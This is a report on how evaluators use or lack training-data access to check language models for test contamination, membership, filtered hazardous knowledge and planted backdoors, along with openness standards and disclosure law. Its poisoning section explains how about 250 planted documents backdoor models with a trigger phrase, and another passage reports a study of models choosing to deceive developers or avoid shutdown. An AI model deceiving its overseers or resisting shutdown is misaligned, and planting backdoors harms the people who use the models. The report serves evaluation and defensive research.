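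Evaluators can check for contamination in Llemma, a family of mathematics models released with its training data. Its developers searched the data and found a few GSM8K problems. The models did about as well on GSM1k, a new test of similar problems, which shows that the contamination hardly affected their GSM8K scores.

An evaluator who only wants to measure a model's capability can often use a new test instead of checking the training data. But someone has to write a replacement for each old test, and the replacement only works until its questions leak. Scale AI kept GSM1k private to prevent such a leak.

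Without the training data, an evaluator can still give a model the start of a test question and see whether it completes the rest word for word, but a developer can train a model not to do this. Test makers can also add a "canary string", a unique marker that developers can use to filter the page out of their training data, but people often copy the questions without the marker.

In a 2025 conference paper, Zhang, Klyman and colleagues argue that developers should either release their training data or report how much it overlaps with the test data alongside their test scores. They examined one leading model from each of 30 developers, as of September 2024. Four models had open training data, and the developers of five more had published overlap figures and their method. The other 21 had neither, including the MoE models Arctic, DBRX and Jamba 1.5. None of the 41 entries that Islam and Zaman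 assessed in 2026 reported enough to meet their stricter criterion.

Published figures would help, but readers have to trust them. GPT-4 was one of the nine models that passed. OpenAI had reported no contamination on a set of programming problems, but outsiders later found a suspicious pattern, in which GPT-4 solved all ten of the older problems they tried and none of the newer ones.

### Was a given text used?

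An evaluator might want to know whether a model was trained on a particular text, such as leaked medical records, a hazardous laboratory protocol or a description of the evaluation itself. An evaluator who has the corpus can find out with one search. Otherwise, the main method is membership inference, which relies on models usually predicting text they have trained on slightly better than other text.

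The simplest version measures a model's loss (its prediction error) on the text and treats a low loss as a sign that the model was trained on it. But some text is easy to predict even for a model that has never seen it. Better versions compare the loss with another model's loss on the same text, with how well an ordinary compression program shrinks the text, or with the model's loss on slightly altered copies.

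Researchers often score these methods by AUC, the probability that a method ranks a random text from the training data above a random text from outside it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect method gives 1. Duan and colleagues tested five methods on the Pythia models, whose training data, the Pile, is public, so they knew the right answers. Nearly every AUC was below 0.6, even for the largest model, which has 12 billion parameters. The exception was program code, where the best result was about 0.72.

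The researchers give two main reasons why these methods struggle to tell whether a text was in the training data. Developers train on a huge amount of text and usually go through it about once, so each document has little effect on the model. Much of an unseen document may also appear elsewhere in the corpus, which makes it hard to separate from seen text. An evaluator looking for a leaked document can also miss a slightly edited copy. When the researchers changed a few words of a training text, the methods confidently classified it as unseen.

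Some earlier studies reported much better results, which Duan and colleagues attribute to a flaw in the tests. The tests compared training text with documents written after the model's training ended, so a method could do well by telling old text from new.

In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) tested whether using much more computation makes it easier to tell if a model was trained on a given text. They trained over 4,000 small models, with up to a billion parameters, on random halves of a dataset taken from C4. For any text in the dataset, about half of the models had trained on it and half had not. They could then check which group's typical loss on the text was closer to the tested model's loss.

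Attempts to identify training documents clearly beat guessing, but under normal training conditions the AUC never reached 0.7, and for the largest model it was 0.553. Repeating data made detection easier: training a 44-million-parameter model twice on half the data, instead of once on all of it, raised the AUC from 0.620 to 0.744. OLMoE was trained on about a quarter of its documents twice, so those documents may be easier to detect than the rest.

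An outsider can't easily use this method on a model with undisclosed data, because it requires many similar models trained on samples of similar text. Even with unlimited computing power, the outsider would first have to guess what the corpus contains.

Testing many documents together is more promising. *Scaling Up Membership Inference* (Puerto, Gubri and colleagues, 2024) argues that membership inference works on language models only when there are multiple documents to test. If a method has an AUC of 0.55 on single paragraphs and its scores are normally distributed, averaging over 100 independent paragraphs would raise the AUC to about 0.90. Paragraphs from one source are not fully independent, so the real gain would be smaller. A newspaper with thousands of articles therefore has a reasonable chance of finding out whether a developer used its archive, while a patient with one leaked record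 has very little.

### Was dangerous knowledge removed?

Some developers, including OpenAI for its gpt-oss models, say they filter dangerous material out of the pretraining text. Filtering matters most for open-weight models, because anyone who downloads the weights can fine-tune the model to stop refusing dangerous requests, but it is harder to add knowledge the model never learned.

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested the effects of filtering training data. The team, from EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute, trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens each and used a two-stage filter on the text for some of them.

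1. A program looked for technical terms from a list that a language model had drawn up from 24,453 biology documents. It passed any document with fewer than two of these terms, which was about 92% of the pretraining text.
2. A small classifier, trained partly on examples that experts had labelled, read the remaining documents and decided which to remove.

The strictest version skipped the classifier and removed all the documents caught by the first stage, which were 8.4% of the pretraining documents. A looser version used the classifier in the last part of training, where it removed 5.0% of documents instead of 9.4%. Filtering used less than 1% as much computation as training.

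The team measured knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a set of questions about biology that is related to weapons but not dangerous in itself. Without answer options, the filtered models did no better than chance, though they matched the unfiltered model on general tests. The team then tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning the models on relevant scientific papers. The filtering held up for as many as 10,000 steps, on about 300 million tokens, while other safeguards have usually failed within a few hundred steps. One of those, which scrambles a model's internal processing of dangerous topics, failed even when the team fine-tuned on ordinary Wikipedia text.

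The models trained on filtered data could still use dangerous information that someone put in the prompt, and no combination of defences withstood both fine-tuning and such a prompt. Filtering seems to work for precise facts but not for general tendencies. When other researchers removed toxic text from training data, the resulting models were sometimes easier to manipulate.

An evaluator with a model's corpus could run a similar filter over it and see how much dangerous text was left. Outsiders mostly can't confirm developers' claims about filtering this way. O'Brien and colleagues reviewed the developers that had mentioned filtering by August 2025 and found that none gave precise details of what it had removed, how much, by what method, or how it had checked the result.

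Outsiders who have the weights can instead test what the model learned. Questioning it can understate its knowledge, because it may refuse questions it could answer. Multiple-choice tests can overstate its knowledge. On the original WMDP-Bio, always picking the longest answer scores 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. Fine-tuning is a better test. If dangerous knowledge appears after a few dozen steps, the model almost certainly had it already, and if it takes thousands, the knowledge was probably missing.

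Trying to restore the filtered knowledge is a good but imperfect substitute for inspecting the corpus. O'Brien and colleagues could compare each filtered model with an unfiltered version, which outsiders testing gpt-oss don't have. A failed attempt to restore the knowledge also doesn't prove that a better attempt would fail. And evaluators can't tell without the corpus whether the filter removed useful medical text along with the dangerous material.

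### Was harmful text planted?

Developers collect training text from the public web, where anyone can publish, so an attacker can try to plant documents that give a model a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a trigger phrase. Many people assumed that larger models were safer from this because the planted text would be a smaller share of their training text.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that the share of poisoned documents in the training data hardly affects whether an attack succeeds. They trained dense models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters and planted the same number of poisoned documents in each corpus. About 250 were enough to poison models of every size, although the largest models trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For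 the 13-billion-parameter model, the poisoned documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens.

The backdoor in these experiments was mild, as it only made the models produce gibberish. The researchers tested only models far smaller than today's largest, and further training on clean text weakened a similar backdoor. But the number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share of the training data when the researchers fine-tuned a chat model to comply with harmful requests after a trigger.

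Behavioural tests are a poor substitute for the training data when checking for backdoors. A backdoored model behaves normally without the trigger, so an evaluator could run thousands of ordinary tests without detecting the backdoor. Souly and colleagues warn that typical evaluations can miss such backdoors for this reason.

The corpus is most useful when evaluators already know what to look for. If a user finds a phrase that makes a model behave strangely, an evaluator can find every document that contains it, trace where those documents came from and warn others who used the same sources. Without such a clue, the search is very hard, since 250 planted documents would be about one in 12 million of the 3.1 billion in OLMoE's corpus. A scan for unusual repeated phrases might find crude attempts, but a careful attacker could make planted documents look ordinary.

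A released corpus is much better for finding planted pages than one that outsiders have to rebuild. An attacker can delete or change a planted page after the developer has collected it, so a rebuilt copy might not contain the original.

Published data could also help attackers, who could study which kinds of page get through a developer's filters. That is a real drawback, though even without seeing a corpus, an attacker can publish text on the web and hope it ends up in the training data. Openness helped the defenders in this case. EleutherAI had published its code, checkpoints and saved training state, which let Souly and colleagues restart the training of a Pythia model from its halfway point for some of their experiments.

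### Where did a behaviour come from?

When a model states a false fact, reproduces a private address or deceives someone in a test, an evaluator can start tracing the source by searching the training text for the model's words. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that does this for three of Ai2's models, one of which appears to be OLMoE. The tool searches 4.6 trillion tokens in about 4.5 seconds.

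The search is fast because the team prepared a list of every position in the corpus, sorted alphabetically by the text that follows it. All the places where "the Space Needle was built" occurs are next to each other in this list, so a program can find them quickly, as a person finds a word in a dictionary. OLMoTrace looks up the text starting at each position in the model's answer and finds the longest run of text that also occurs in the corpus. It keeps the runs made of the rarest words, fetches up to ten documents for each, and ranks the documents by how well they fit the whole conversation.

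In one example, a model correctly solved a competition mathematics problem, and the tool found a step of the model's calculation word for word in the fine-tuning data. In another, a phrase from a story the model wrote also appeared in fan fiction about *The Hobbit*.

A match in OLMoTrace doesn't show that the document caused the answer, as Liu, Blanton and colleagues point out. The model might have learned the same thing from many other pages. OLMoTrace also misses sources whose wording has changed. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports a test on program code with renamed variables. OLMoTrace did better than a rival method on pieces of seven tokens, but on pieces longer than 15 tokens it ranked the true source much lower than the rival did, because each renamed variable interrupts a match.

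To show that text caused a behaviour, researchers have to train models with and without that text. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) did this for text about AI in *Alignment Pretraining*. They suspected that stories and articles about dangerous AI might teach models to behave the same way. They trained four versions of a 6.9-billion-parameter model and gave them scenarios with two actions to choose from, one of which was misaligned, such as deceiving the developers or avoiding shutdown. For two of the versions, about 1% of the training text consisted of documents they had written about AI systems in situations similar to some of these scenarios.

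| Training text | Misaligned choices, scenarios covered by the documents | Misaligned choices, other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misbehaving AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The documents about well-behaved AI had by far the largest effect, including on scenarios they did not cover. Much of this effect remained after fine-tuning. When prompted to give helpful, honest and harmless answers, the fine-tuned version of the model trained on them made misaligned choices 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text.

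After fine-tuning, the model trained on documents about misbehaving AI made fewer misaligned choices than the one trained on ordinary text. The researchers suggest that fine-tuning may correct bad behavior more easily when the model has learned it clearly. An evaluator who finds such documents in a corpus therefore can't assume they made the finished model worse.

In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) instead changed the text by adding comments based on a "constitution", a list of values they wrote for the model. Another model wrote these short first-person comments on about 10% of the training documents. They trained one version of their 3-billion-parameter model on the comments throughout pretraining and another on the same comments only in the final stage. They then fine-tuned all versions identically.

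The model's values depended heavily on when the comments were added to its training. In moral dilemmas unlike anything in the comments, the version trained on the comments from the start chose the risky option 19 percentage points less often than the version trained on them late. In a smaller model with less training, the gap was only 4 points. But the late version was at least as good at resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals.

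The two papers report different effects from adding text late in training. Tice and colleagues got most of the benefit by adding their documents only in the last 10% of training, while the late comments in the other study had no effect on choices in the dilemmas. The teams used different text and different tests, so both could be right. An evaluator trying to explain a behaviour should therefore find out whether and when the model saw the relevant text. Finding out when requires the training order as well as the corpus.

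The fine-tuning data matters too, because the benefit in the dilemmas appeared only when Minder and colleagues fine-tuned on answers written in the same style as the comments. When they removed every fine-tuning example that cited a particular article of the constitution, the model that had seen the comments from the start still cited that article, at 21% of the usual rate on average, while a model that had not seen the comments never did. Someone with only the fine-tuning data could not have explained those citations.

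Without the corpus, evaluators can run experiments like these on other models and learn what kinds of text can produce a behaviour, but they can't tell whether such text caused the behaviour in a particular model. Even with the corpus, a full answer requires a lot of computing time, since each training run by Tice and colleagues took about 20,000 hours on H100 processors.

### Which results apply to MoE models

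The GSM1k comparison includes two MoE models, Mixtral and DBRX. OLMoTrace can search an MoE model's training text as easily as a dense model's, because it doesn't use the weights. The experiments by Duan, Hayes, O'Brien and Tice and their colleagues all used dense models, as did the pretraining experiments on planted text.

The filtering result probably carries over best to MoE models, because no model, whatever its architecture, can memorise a fact missing from its training text. The number of fine-tuning steps needed to restore the filtered knowledge could still differ. Membership inference might work better on MoE models. Nakamura and colleagues' trivia results suggest that adding experts lets a model store more individual facts, and it might also let the model store more traces of individual documents.

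The effect of planted text is harder to predict. If the router sent most of it to the same few experts, they might learn the backdoor from fewer documents, whereas spreading it widely might mean more documents were needed. OLMoE would be a good model for testing this because researchers could add harmless triggers to its public corpus and continue training from one of its checkpoints.

### How much access evaluators need

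For many safety decisions, evaluators can test what a model does without seeing its training text. They can measure ability with a new test whether or not an old one leaked, and they can fine-tune the model to see how easily dangerous knowledge returns. Testing is not enough for backdoors, because evaluators can't try every possible trigger phrase. It is also weak when a behaviour appears in a few tests and nobody knows how widely it extends. Finding the source of the behaviour in the training data could help evaluators decide what to test next.

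Computers can quickly run targeted checks on a corpus that is too large for people to read. Reading OLMoE's trillions of tokens at 250 words a minute, day and night, would take one person more than 20,000 years, but OLMoTrace searches a corpus of similar size in seconds. *Deep Ignorance* filtered its text in a day and a half on 80 processors. The objection that a corpus is too large to inspect is much stronger for open-ended questions, such as whether it contains anything that might make a model deceptive, because nobody yet knows exactly what to search for.

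The most serious objection to publishing a corpus is that it can expose private or hazardous text. Liu, Blanton and colleagues acknowledge that their tool makes personal information, copyrighted text and toxic content in the training data easier to find. O'Brien and colleagues released their models and code but withheld the documents they had filtered out, as a precaution. Publishing dangerous text as a separate collection after filtering it out would make it easier for attackers to find.

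Evaluators don't always need the training data to be public. A search service that returned only the number of matches would let them check for test questions, known documents and suspicious phrases, while revealing little of the text. The developer would have to limit searches for people's names and addresses, since even a count can confirm that a private record is in the data. Scanning for dangerous knowledge requires the full text, which the developer could share with an auditor under a confidentiality agreement.

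Experiments that retrain a model also need training text, but often any suitable corpus will do. The membership inference, filtering and behaviour studies here used public corpora: the Pile, C4, DCLM and a newer version of Dolma. Safety researchers therefore need some good open corpora, even if most developers keep theirs private. They would still need the developer's own training text to find out why a particular model behaves as it does.

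## How disclosure is measured and what the law requires

The best-known definition of open source AI and the disclosure laws of the European Union and California all require developers to publish information about their training data, but none requires the complete text. A developer could comply with all three and still leave safety evaluators unable to search that text for a test question. Audits have found that most open-weight developers publish much less than the definition requires.

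### Two definitions of an open model

The Open Source Initiative (OSI), a non-profit organisation, maintains the standard definition of open source software. In October 2024 it released a definition of open source AI, which requires that anyone be free to use, study, modify and share the system for any purpose. The developer must therefore release the parameters, all the code for training and data processing, and what OSI calls "data information".

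Data information must be detailed enough for "a skilled person" to build "a substantially equivalent system". It has three parts:

- a complete description of all the training data, including any that the developer can't share, with its origin and the methods used to select, label and filter it
- a list of the public data and where to find it
- a list of the data that outsiders can get from third parties, even if they have to pay.

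OSI's own explanation is slightly stricter than the definition itself, which requires only a list of places to get data that others may freely copy and pass on. In its FAQ, *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0*, OSI writes that developers must share that data.

The Model Openness Framework by White and colleagues sorts releases into three classes, each of which includes everything in the class below. The lowest class requires a data card, a document with summary statistics about the training data, and the highest requires the datasets themselves. The table lists the standards from least to most demanding about data.

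| Standard | What it requires about data | Mixtral 8x7B | OLMoE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework, Class III ("Open Model") | A data card | Falls short | Appears to qualify |
| Framework, Class II ("Open Tooling") | A data card, along with training and evaluation code | Falls short | Appears to qualify |
| OSI definition | Full data information and the processing code | Failed OSI's trial | Would probably pass |
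| Framework, Class I ("Open Science") | The datasets and the processing code | Falls short | Appears to qualify |

Mixtral has Apache 2.0 weights and a published paper, but Mistral AI never released even summary statistics about the training text, so the model doesn't qualify for the framework's lowest class. Mixtral also failed when OSI's volunteers tested the definition on existing models, as did xAI's Grok, while Ai2's dense OLMo passed. OSI stresses that these results are not certifications, and its list doesn't mention OLMoE. Ai2 published OLMoE's corpus, code and checkpoints, so that model should pass too. A formal assessment would also have to check smaller requirements, such as whether Ai2 released the final state of the training algorithm, which the framework requires.

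The two standards would probably classify Soofi S differently. The German consortium trained it partly on a newspaper archive that the consortium is not allowed to republish. OSI's definition allows this if the consortium tells others where they can license the articles. The framework's top class requires the dataset itself, so Soofi S would not qualify.

### The dispute over withheld data

OSI's director, Stefano Maffulli, called the work on the definition "a difficult journey" (BigDATAwire, 2024). People disagreed most about whether a developer could withhold training data and still call a model open source.

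OSI's main argument is that a developer may be legally allowed to train on a text but not to redistribute it. All Things Open cites the EU's exceptions for text and data mining, which permit training on copyrighted works but not redistributing them. Privacy law restricts the sharing of medical records, and a book can be in the public domain in one country and under copyright in another. OSI feared that a stricter rule would confine open source AI to a tiny niche while closed developers trained on everything else. The small size of the openly licensed Common Pile supports this concern.

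OSI also argues that training data isn't equivalent to source code. Programmers change a program by editing its source code, whereas people who modify a language model usually start from the weights. The volunteers who helped write the definition judged that the code for training and data processing is more useful for modifying a model than the data is.

Critics reply that a model can't be truly open source without public data because outsiders can't fully reproduce it or check its security, according to Techzine's *Open-source definition of AI is here, but data remains point of discussion*. Others object to a single threshold. In ITPro's *New definition of open source AI is “flawed”, experts say*, Peter Zaitsev, founder of the database company Percona, says OSI should help define a "spectrum" instead. But a contributor to the OSI forum thread *Open Source AI needs to require data to be viable*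 wanted a yes-or-no definition, as for software.

The compromise works fairly well for people who want to build on a model, but badly for people who want to investigate one. Two groups made close copies of LLaMA 1 from a description that was less detailed than OSI now requires, so a skilled person probably could build an equivalent system. OSI suggests that a hospital could use a description of unshareable medical data to assemble a similar dataset from its own patients. That would help the hospital train a model, but the hospital couldn't use the new dataset to check whether the original data contained a test question or a planted document.

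Developers also decide for themselves which data they can't share, and OSI doesn't review individual models. This loophole has mattered little for open-weight models so far, because their developers rarely publish even the lists that OSI asks for. None of the 27 open-weight entries in Islam and Zaman's audit met its criterion based on those lists.

### Audits of openness and transparency

In *Rethinking open source generative AI* (2024), Andreas Liesenfeld and Mark Dingemanse rated more than 45 text and image generators on 14 aspects of openness, including training data, documentation and licensing. They marked each aspect open, partly open or closed, and found that many models that developers called open source were open-weight at best. The "partly open" mark is useful for a model like JetMoE, whose developers named its public data sources but didn't release the processed text.

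The Foundation Model Transparency Index, led by researchers at Stanford University, scores companies out of 100. It covers how a company built its main model, what the model is like and how people use it. The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40 in 2025. These averages aren't strictly comparable because the researchers changed their method. In 2024 they began asking companies to submit information, which probably raised scores, and in 2025 they changed the questions and added companies such as DeepSeek, Alibaba and xAI. Still, Islam and Zaman note that the 2025 edition found persistent gaps in what companies disclosed about data and computation.

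Islam and Zaman applied 24 pretraining indicators from the 2025 index to 41 releases. Fifteen cover the data's origin, processing and properties. The other nine cover computation, training methods, dependence on earlier models, and overlap between training and test data.

The 27 open-weight entries averaged 5.19 points, and the 14 open-source entries averaged 16.07. The auditors acknowledge that part of this difference follows from how they defined the groups. Every open-source entry earned a point for its training code and another for replicable data, and no open-weight entry earned either. Four more criteria concern user data and licensed data, and a developer can earn these points by stating that it used no such data. These six criteria account for about 5.7 of the 10.9 points between the averages.

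The table lists the audit's entries for Mixtral and for DeepSeek's MoE models, with the dense OLMo 3 for comparison.

| Entry | Total score (of 24) | Data criteria met (of 15) |
|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B | 1 | 0 |
| DeepSeekMoE | 6 | 3 |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 6 | 3 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 5 | 1 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 4 | 1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 3 | 1 |
| OLMo 3 | 17 | 13 |

Mixtral earned its only point for describing the stages of its training. DeepSeek's total fell from 6 for its first two MoE models to 3 for V4-Flash, but its data disclosure declined only once, with DeepSeek-V3 (December 2024). That model lost the points for the methods and purposes of data processing, so its only remaining point for data disclosure was for data size. DeepSeek later lost points on hardware and on whether it had built the model from an earlier one, but its score for data disclosure has not changed since V3.

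OpenAI's GPT-5.6 extracted the audit's evidence and proposed the scores, and both researchers then checked every score. The second researcher saw the first one's decisions, so the audit gives no independent measure of how reliable the scoring was.

Yes-or-no criteria also produce some odd results. No entry earned the point for giving third parties access to the data, not even those whose corpus anyone can download, apparently because the criterion requires the name of at least one independent organisation with access. Meta published how much computation it used to train Llama 3.1, but got no point because it didn't explain how it measured or estimated the figure.

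The audit's most important limit for MoE models is its choice of entries. All 14 open-source entries appear to be dense, so the audit has no score for OLMoE, Nemotron 3 Nano or Soofi S. Instella-MoE and Snowball came out after the search ended on 29 August 2026. OLMoE would probably score close to the 15 to 17 points of Ai2's dense models, because Ai2 released much the same parts for it.

### The EU's training-data summary

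The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose AI models, which include large language models, to publish a summary of the training content for every such model on the EU market. The summary is mainly meant to help copyright holders and others enforce their rights.

Under the EU AI Act, developers of open-source models don't have to prepare technical documentation for regulators or give information to companies that build the model into products, but they still have to publish a summary of the training data and adopt a copyright policy. The exemption doesn't cover models that pose a "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training takes more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Large MoE models can stay below that threshold. Training DeepSeek-V3 took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the threshold, by the standard estimate, which counts only active parameters.

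Developers must use the template in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). The template covers all stages of training, and the amount of detail it requires varies by source.

| Source of training data | What the developer has to disclose |
|---|---|
| Large public datasets | The name and a link |
| Smaller public datasets | A general description |
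| Data licensed from rights holders | Whether it used any, and whether this was text, images or something else |
| Other private datasets | The names of the main ones if publicly known, otherwise a general description |
| Websites it crawled itself | Its crawlers, the dates, the kinds of site, and the top 10% of domains by amount of content |
| User data | Whether it used any, and from which of its products |
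| Synthetic data | The AI models that generated it |

Developers don't have to state in the template what share of training came from each source. They report the amount of text by ticking one of three boxes: under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or more than 10 trillion. DeepSeek-V3's 14.8 trillion tokens and Qwen3's 36 trillion both fall in the top box, so their developers had already disclosed more about size than the template requires.

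A public dataset counts as "large" if it makes up more than 3% of all the public data of its type. In OLMoE's corpus, only the filtered web pages from DCLM exceed 3%, since the next-largest source, StarCoder, supplies 2.5%. Ai2 could therefore name only DCLM and describe the other six sources in general terms.

The rule for web pages also leaves a gap. A developer that crawls the web itself has to list the main domains it crawled. But the template treats Common Crawl snapshots as public datasets, so a developer that took the same pages from there could instead name Common Crawl and outline how it selected the pages.

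The questions about synthetic data could bring out new information, because a developer that trained a model on a rival's outputs would have to name the rival's model. If DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba answered these questions fully in the summaries for their latest models, they would confirm or deny the American accusations of distillation, though outsiders would have no easy way to check a denial.

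### Deadlines and enforcement

The duty began on 2 August 2025. Developers of models already on the EU market by then, such as Mixtral and DeepSeek-V3, have until 2 August 2027 to publish the summary, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. They may leave gaps in it if they can't recover the information without disproportionate effort, but they have to explain why. Developers of newer models have to publish the summary by the time they put the model on the market.

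The Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce these rules on 2 August 2026. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can check whether a developer has filled in the template properly, but it won't check whether the developer trained on a particular work.

An amendment known as the AI omnibus postponed other parts of the Act. According to Gao's article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (2026), the rules for high-risk AI systems now start in December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system. The AI Office's powers over model developers began on schedule. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the Office sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026.

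### The first published summaries

In January 2026, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz searched for public summaries of training content and found four (*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, 2026). They also found a similar document for Microsoft's Phi-4, but it was unclear whether Microsoft meant it as the official summary. They graded all five documents for transparency and usefulness on 242 points, such as whether the developer had given a contact address or a working description of its crawler. Transparency means that the information is clear, complete, consistent and correct, and usefulness means that people can find and understand it.

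| Model and developer | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Apertus (Swiss AI Initiative) | A | A+ |
| Bria 3.2 (Bria AI) | B+ | A |
| SmolLM3 (Hugging Face) | B+ | B+ |
| Bielik v3 (SpeakLeash) | B+ | C+ |
| Phi-4 (Microsoft) | D | F |

None of the five is an MoE model. Blankvoort and colleagues found no summary from Mistral AI, OpenAI or xAI, which have all released MoE weights, or from Google, Meta or Anthropic. Microsoft had released Phi-3.5-MoE in 2024, but the company's document covered the dense Phi-4. Microsoft left out whole sections and answered a question about public data by stating that "Microsoft follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information".

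The grades measure how well a developer completed the form, not how much a reader learns about the data. Bria AI trained its image generator only on licensed material, for which the template requires very little information, so its summary received good grades without having to name any sources.

SpeakLeash's Bielik is a modified version of a Mistral model. Under the template, a developer that modifies another company's model has to summarize only the data it added. SpeakLeash could therefore comply fully even if the text used to train the Mistral model remained undisclosed. The same would apply to an MoE model upcycled from another company's model. The original developer would have to publish its own summary, but it has until 2027 to do so if the model was released before August 2025.

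### California's law and xAI's challenge

California's Assembly Bill 2013, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires developers to post a "high-level summary" of their training datasets for any generative AI system released since January 2022. The summary must cover 12 topics (Goodwin, 2026). These include the sources of the data, when the developer collected it, and whether it contains copyrighted works or personal information (Tech Newsday, *Judge rejects xAI bid to block California AI training data transparency law*, 2026). The law has no exemption for open-source models and applies whether or not users pay.

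xAI sued on 29 December 2025. Its complaint called the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). The company also argued that the law was too vague, violated its right to free speech, and forced it to give up valuable information without compensation.

Judge Jesus Bernal refused on 4 March 2026 to suspend the law while the case continued (PPC Land, 2026). He found that xAI hadn't shown it was likely to win, but Loring (2026) points out that this is not a ruling that the law is constitutional. xAI appealed, and the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, heard the case on 18 November. The court had not published a decision by 28 November, according to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026).

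The trade-secret argument is stronger for some of the 12 topics than for others. A list of valuable and little-known sources could help a competitor, but a statement that the data includes copyrighted books would not help much. Other developers seem to find the law workable. CAIDP, an advocacy group that supports the law, says in *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* that Anthropic and OpenAI were already preparing to comply.

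### Rebuilding a corpus or searching for tests

A summary that only meets the European template wouldn't let anyone rebuild a corpus, because it can leave out the data mixture, the processing scripts and the names of smaller datasets. On the four-grade scale, such a summary would usually move a model trained on large public datasets from undisclosed to described. Outsiders would learn much less about a model whose developer had crawled or licensed most of the training text.

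Researchers can do far more with Apertus because they have access to more than its summary. Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026), in *From Open Text Models to Open Multimodal Reasoners*, report that anyone can download all the training datasets for version 1.5 and look up their exact versions in a public list. The Apertus team also released the code for preparing the data.

A summary is of limited use to an evaluator looking for test questions in the training data. The evaluator can search any public dataset the summary names, as with JetMoE's sources, but not licensed text or pages the developer crawled itself. A list of domains helps even less. For example, GitHub hosts both the mathematics test GSM8K and a huge amount of ordinary code, so listing GitHub doesn't show whether the training data included the test.

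California's law doesn't expressly require a searchable list of works either, as Popular AI notes. Lawmakers wrote these rules mainly for copyright holders and consumers. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) finds that no legislation yet uses disclosure about generative AI's training data to check whether evaluations are valid.

The European template allows voluntary additions, so a developer could report how much its training data overlaps with common tests. The Commission also recommends that developers tell rights holders, on request, whether they used content from a particular website. Developers could answer the same question for evaluators, which would help when a test is published on its own small website.

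According to *Governing Copyright Responsibly in the Era of Generative AI* (2026), the European Parliament has called for a much stricter rule that would require an itemised list of every copyrighted work used in training. An evaluator could look up a published test by name in such a list. Copies of the test's questions on other web pages would be harder to find, because the list wouldn't include the text of the works.
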